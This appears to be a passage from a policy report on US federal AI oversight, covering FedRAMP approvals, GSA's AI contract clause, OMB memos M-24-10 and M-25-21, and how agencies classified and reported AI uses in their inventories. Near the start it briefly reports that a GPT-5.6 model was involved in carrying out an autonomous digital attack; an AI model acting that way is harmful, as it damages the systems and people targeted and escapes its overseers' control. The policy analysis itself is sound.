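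One reason for caution is that, as Martorana and Stosz had pointed out, passing a security review such as FedRAMP's does not make an AI system's decisions sound. Under M-24-15, approval is not an endorsement of a product. The model inside an approved service can also change. In August 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already approved. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that this came weeks after one of the models was involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. M-24-15's preference for letting companies update services freely makes sense for security fixes, which should not wait for a committee's approval, but it is harder to defend for a new model with new abilities.

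As approvals become quicker, more therefore depends on each agency's own testing and on its contracts.

### Purchasing policy in late 2026

M-24-15 has outlasted the administration that issued it. In November 2026, FedRAMP still cited the memo as the source of its duty to speed up, Will (2026) reports in the FedScoop article *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. The AI search company Perplexity had just become the first to earn a certification in Class C, roughly the old moderate level, under the final 20x rules. ChatGPT and about a dozen other products held pilot certifications in that class, and 12 products, including Gemini, held pilot certifications in Class B, the equivalent of low. Nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process. Not all of these are AI products, and FedRAMP admitted that it lacked data on how widely agencies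 used the pilot services.

OMB issued another memo on contracts, M-26-04, in December 2025 to carry out Trump's order against "woke AI". Under the memo, agencies must require two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, in contracts for large language models.

GSA then wrote a standard AI clause for its own contracts, which matters beyond GSA because many other agencies buy through it. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The companies disliked the "unbiased AI principles" and feared that the clause would shut out open-source AI.

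GSA issued the clause at the end of September 2026, effective 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes several concessions. GSA removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. The clause no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally, unless a contracting officer decides otherwise. Prime contractors need not pass down its rules on foreign control for fully open models, but this exemption does not cover models for which only the weights (the numbers learned in training) are public.

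The government may still run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Vendors must report within seven days any material change that substantially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. This partly addresses the problem of new models inside approved services, though vendors can give notice after the change. The requirement also differs from M-24-18's duty to report serious incidents. The clause expressly covers AI in document and productivity tools, some of which both OMB memos had exempted.

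The clause is currently a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's purchasing regulation that stays in force until GSA withdraws it or adopts a formal rule. GSA has promised another round of public comment before adopting a rule but has set no date. Contracting officers can add the clause to existing contracts but do not have to, so older purchases may continue on weaker terms.

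## The AI use case inventories and the 2025 replacement of M-24-10

People outside government rarely see an agency's AI contracts or impact assessments, but they can see its AI use case inventory, the list of AI uses that each covered agency must publish at least once a year. Trump's 2020 order first required these inventories, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. In 2023, GAO reviewed 20 of the early inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), which compares the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases.

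### What M-24-10 added to the inventories

In 2023 agencies filled in ten fields for each AI use case, including a title, a summary, the stage of development and the techniques involved. None of the fields showed whether a system affected anyone's rights or safety. On 14 August 2024 Martorana's office issued OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), which required agencies to say whether each use case was rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither.

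For uses in either category, agencies also had to report whether they had requested an extension, finished an impact assessment, tested the system in real conditions and obtained an independent evaluation. They had to name the main risks and say whether the AI could take a significant action without human involvement. Other questions covered disparities between groups, notice to the people affected, appeals and opting out.

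| Inventory | Entries | Fields in the public file | Uses in a category needing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | Not asked |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | 351 (16%) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | About 12% |

In December 2024, OMB reported 1,757 AI uses from 37 agencies, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024). Of these, 227 were rights-impacting or safety-impacting, including 145 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). OMB's updated *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 2,133 uses from 41 agencies as of 23 January 2025, with 351 in those two categories.

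OMB had granted extensions for 206 of the first 227 AI uses that M-24-10 treated as risky, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). The deadline of 1 December 2024 therefore had little immediate effect on nine in ten of them. Agencies most often wanted more time to complete independent evaluations and impact assessments and to mitigate new risks. Before granting an extension, OMB also considered whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services.

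Martorana gave a more favorable account on 15 January 2025 in a signed post, *AI in Action: 5 Essential Findings from the 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. She reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of the rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. These figures could be right, because an agency needed an extension if it was missing even one practice. But she wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", which is a misleading description of 206 out of 227. She also said agencies had "more than doubled their AI use" in a year, but the inventories could show only that reported uses had more than doubled.

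The answers varied greatly between agencies. Friedler and Selbst contrast the VA, which had extensions for almost all its risky uses, with the Department of Justice, which took none. Where the VA had finished its evaluations, it described risks at length. It warned that clinicians might rely too heavily on REACH VET, a model that estimates veterans' risk of suicide, and admitted that the model's performance was getting worse. Justice reported 140 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses and entered "None" as the key risks of every one it had to assess, including biometric systems and ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector known for raising false alarms. Its lack of extensions therefore does not show that it was the safer agency.

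### How M-25-21 replaced M-24-10

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. M-24-10 remained in force because it was a separate OMB document and rested on two laws. On 23 January another order gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo. In March the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) urged the government to keep the reporting rules. OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on 3 April, about ten days late.

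Friedler and Selbst found more continuity between the two memos than they had expected. OMB kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the governance boards in large agencies, the interagency council and the public inventories. It also kept most of the minimum practices, including testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training and appeals. An agency whose high-impact AI does not comply "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", and a chief AI officer can still waive individual practices.

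OMB merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI, which covers largely the same systems. But it shortened the list of uses that agencies must presume to be risky. It removed election and voting infrastructure and a group of uses in education, such as detecting cheating, influencing admissions and deciding eligibility for student aid. These uses can still be high-impact if they meet the general definition, but agencies no longer have to presume that they are.

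Under M-25-21, agencies no longer have to notify people affected by AI of adverse decisions or let them opt out in favor of a human. In the earlier hypothetical example, the benefits agency would still need an appeals process for claimants its fraud model had flagged, but M-25-21 would not require it to tell them that it had used AI in their cases.

The duties on discrimination also shrank. M-24-10 had required agencies to mitigate disparities that caused unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that reduced equity. M-25-21 does not use the words "equity" or "bias". It requires agencies to look for effects that may violate civil rights laws and to make "appropriate mitigations". Friedler and Selbst concede that some of this could be editing, because OMB cut the memo from about 14,700 words to 9,700 and merging the categories made some passages redundant. They think a deliberate weakening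 is more likely. Their view is supported by Trump's order that the government stop recognizing disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral rule can discriminate through its effects. That theory is the most relevant one when a model makes more errors about older people without anyone intending it.

Friedler and Selbst attribute the continuity to the memos' function. Principles such as fairness or reliability are too general for an agency to act on, and OMB cannot write separate rules for thousands of systems. Any administration therefore needs what they call an "intermediate instrument", with steps specific enough to check but general enough for both a hospital and a wildlife service. They also cite more ordinary reasons: the inventory was already required by law, some officials had worked on AI policy in earlier administrations, and starting again would have meant repeating a long process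 of drafting and public comment.

Friedler and Selbst's argument better explains why some memo of this kind survived than why particular safeguards did. Canada has the same need, but it scores each system with a questionnaire and adds requirements as the score rises. They also acknowledge that leaving so much to agencies makes uneven compliance likely, and that the rules depend on each administration's willingness to enforce them.

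### What agencies did by the new deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI. For uses without an extension, M-24-10's deadline had been 16 months earlier, and it had passed four months before OMB replaced the memo.

Agencies also had to publish new compliance plans by 30 September 2025. FedScoop (2025) located roughly 20 of them. A 43-day government shutdown then delayed the inventories, which agencies had to publish by 28 January 2026. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to include a use when in doubt and not to withhold one to avoid embarrassment. But agencies had to answer the questions on safeguards only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed. An agency could therefore avoid those questions by reclassifying a system or returning it to a pilot.

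As the deadline arrived in April 2026, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The VA had filled in the safeguard answers for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had moved four others to pre-deployment or retirement. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Department of Energy reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, although its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

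The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general called for better classification of such uses and for an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency's 2024 compliance plan had mentioned such a board, so a published plan is weak evidence that an agency has done what the plan describes.

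Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes some improvements, including a detailed entry for a translation tool used in immigration interviews. That entry also showed that the tool had been in use for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. The department lowered the rating of an identity-checking app for travelers without giving a reason and erased its earlier answers about the app's safeguards. It also moved a license plate reader back to pilot status and deleted the answers for that tool, all of which had read "in-progress". Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, though agencies should apply them where practicable.

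Nearly all of this evidence covers only what agencies reported. An agency may have run a test and left the field blank, and a completed field does not show that the test was good.

### Tracing the same systems from year to year

The total rose by 69 percent from 2024 to 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a larger increase, 105 percent, because it starts from the first 2024 count of 1,757. Neither percentage measures the growth in AI itself. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, more than a quarter of the whole increase, mainly because it began to list research and development projects. Asked whether agencies were using more AI or reporting it better, Brookings Institution researcher Valerie Wirtschafter said "It's probably both and also NASA" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

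Following individual systems shows better what changed, but it is difficult because the 2024 file has no identification numbers and agencies often rename their systems. Das and colleagues first paired entries from the same agency whose titles matched exactly or nearly so. They then scored the remaining possible pairs for similarity, giving 72 percent of the weight to titles, 20 percent to descriptions and 8 percent to the office responsible. An algorithm chose the best set of one-to-one pairs, and the lead author checked those above a minimum score. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" passed this check, while "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" did not.

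The method linked 1,332 of the 2024 entries, or 62 percent, to entries in 2025. The rest may have ended, or agencies may have renamed, merged or split them beyond recognition. The results therefore describe only the uses the method could trace, which may be the ones that changed least. The researchers chose the weights and cutoffs because no standard test exists for matching such records.

Agencies had classified 272 of the linked uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, they classified 228 of these as high-impact, 16 as "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", which requires a written reason, and 28 as "not high-impact", which does not. They gave no reason for 18 of those 28. Agencies also classified 13 uses as high-impact in 2025 that had been in neither category in 2024.

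Some of the 44 downgrades may have been correct, since an agency could have changed how it used a system or been too cautious in 2024. Readers cannot tell because the explanations contain so little detail. Justice used the same sentence, which restates OMB's definition, for all 32 uses it placed in the "presumed" category.

The entries for PATTERN, which scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, show how arbitrary the labels can be. The 2024 inventory listed it twice, both times as rights-impacting. The 2025 inventory also listed it twice, and both entries described its output as a risk score. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which is also part of the Department of Justice, did not.

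The entry for Hurricane Score changed more. Immigration and Customs Enforcement began using the system in 2019 to rate, on a scale of one to five, how likely a person awaiting an immigration decision was to abscond. In 2024 the agency named false positives and bias as risks and reported a process for contesting the result. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives, no longer listed country of origin among the model's inputs, and said that the law ruled out an appeal. It explained none of these changes and listed the system as retired in the July 2026 update.

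### Fewer blanks, but not always more information

By some measures the 2025 inventory is the best so far. Das and colleagues found that agencies named a type of AI for 99.3 percent of entries, up from 44.4 percent in 2023. Where agencies were required to say who had developed a system, they left the answer blank in under 3 percent of entries, down from about one in five in 2024. OMB also added questions on staff training and on fail-safes.

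Much of the improvement came from the Justice Department, which had left many questions blank the year before. It accounted for 105 of the 140 linked uses that gained a description of their data. By contrast, the VA gave less information about its Care Assessment Needs score, a model of patients' health risks. In 2024 it had listed the data behind the score and named race, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the inputs, but in 2025 it left those answers blank.

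The most striking gap is on harm, where agencies gave no answer about potential impacts for 102 deployed high-impact uses (44.9 percent). However, 94 of these were at the VA, and the researchers used OMB's combined file as it stood in April 2026. The VA later updated 90 uses and withdrew four from deployment, which apparently accounts for all 94. The figure is therefore a fair criticism of the combined file but overstates how much remains unanswered.

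Other information disappeared because OMB stopped asking for it. The 2025 form has no question on whether an AI system can act without human involvement, how agencies detect disparities between groups, or whether people receive notice. Common commercial tools moved to a separate list, in which each agency reports whether it uses AI for any of 20 tasks. This saves a lot of paperwork, but the list doesn't cover the data or oversight behind tools such as Microsoft Copilot, which 37 of 45 agencies named.

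Even complete entries are short. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes the descriptions as typically one sentence long, too short to explain how an agency uses a system. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, a visible revision history and a stated reason for every change of category. These changes would cost little compared with the safeguards.

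### The dispute over "principal basis"

Agencies often justify a lower classification by saying that the AI is not the "principal basis" for a decision. OMB kept this test from M-24-10, where it had replaced the broader "a basis". Friedler told FedScoop in 2026 that the phrase makes little technical sense, because AI usually informs a person who then decides. She would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to determine. However, her test would also cover many minor uses, the same problem commenters had raised about the draft of M-24-10.

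In August 2026, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, where Martorana was once chief information officer, advised agencies that most AI used in hiring is not high-impact, even though OMB presumes that AI used for employment decisions is. The office's reasoning, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), is that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review supplies the justification for the decision. The office said agencies had been "overly cautious" and that AI could make hiring faster and better.

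Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. An AI system that summarizes an applicant's record and recommends whether to hire the person can have a large effect on the outcome without being subject to the minimum practices. A high-impact label would require the agency to test the tool but, as the personnel office itself pointed out, would not ban it.

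The office's reasoning also assumes that officials have time for an independent review. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).
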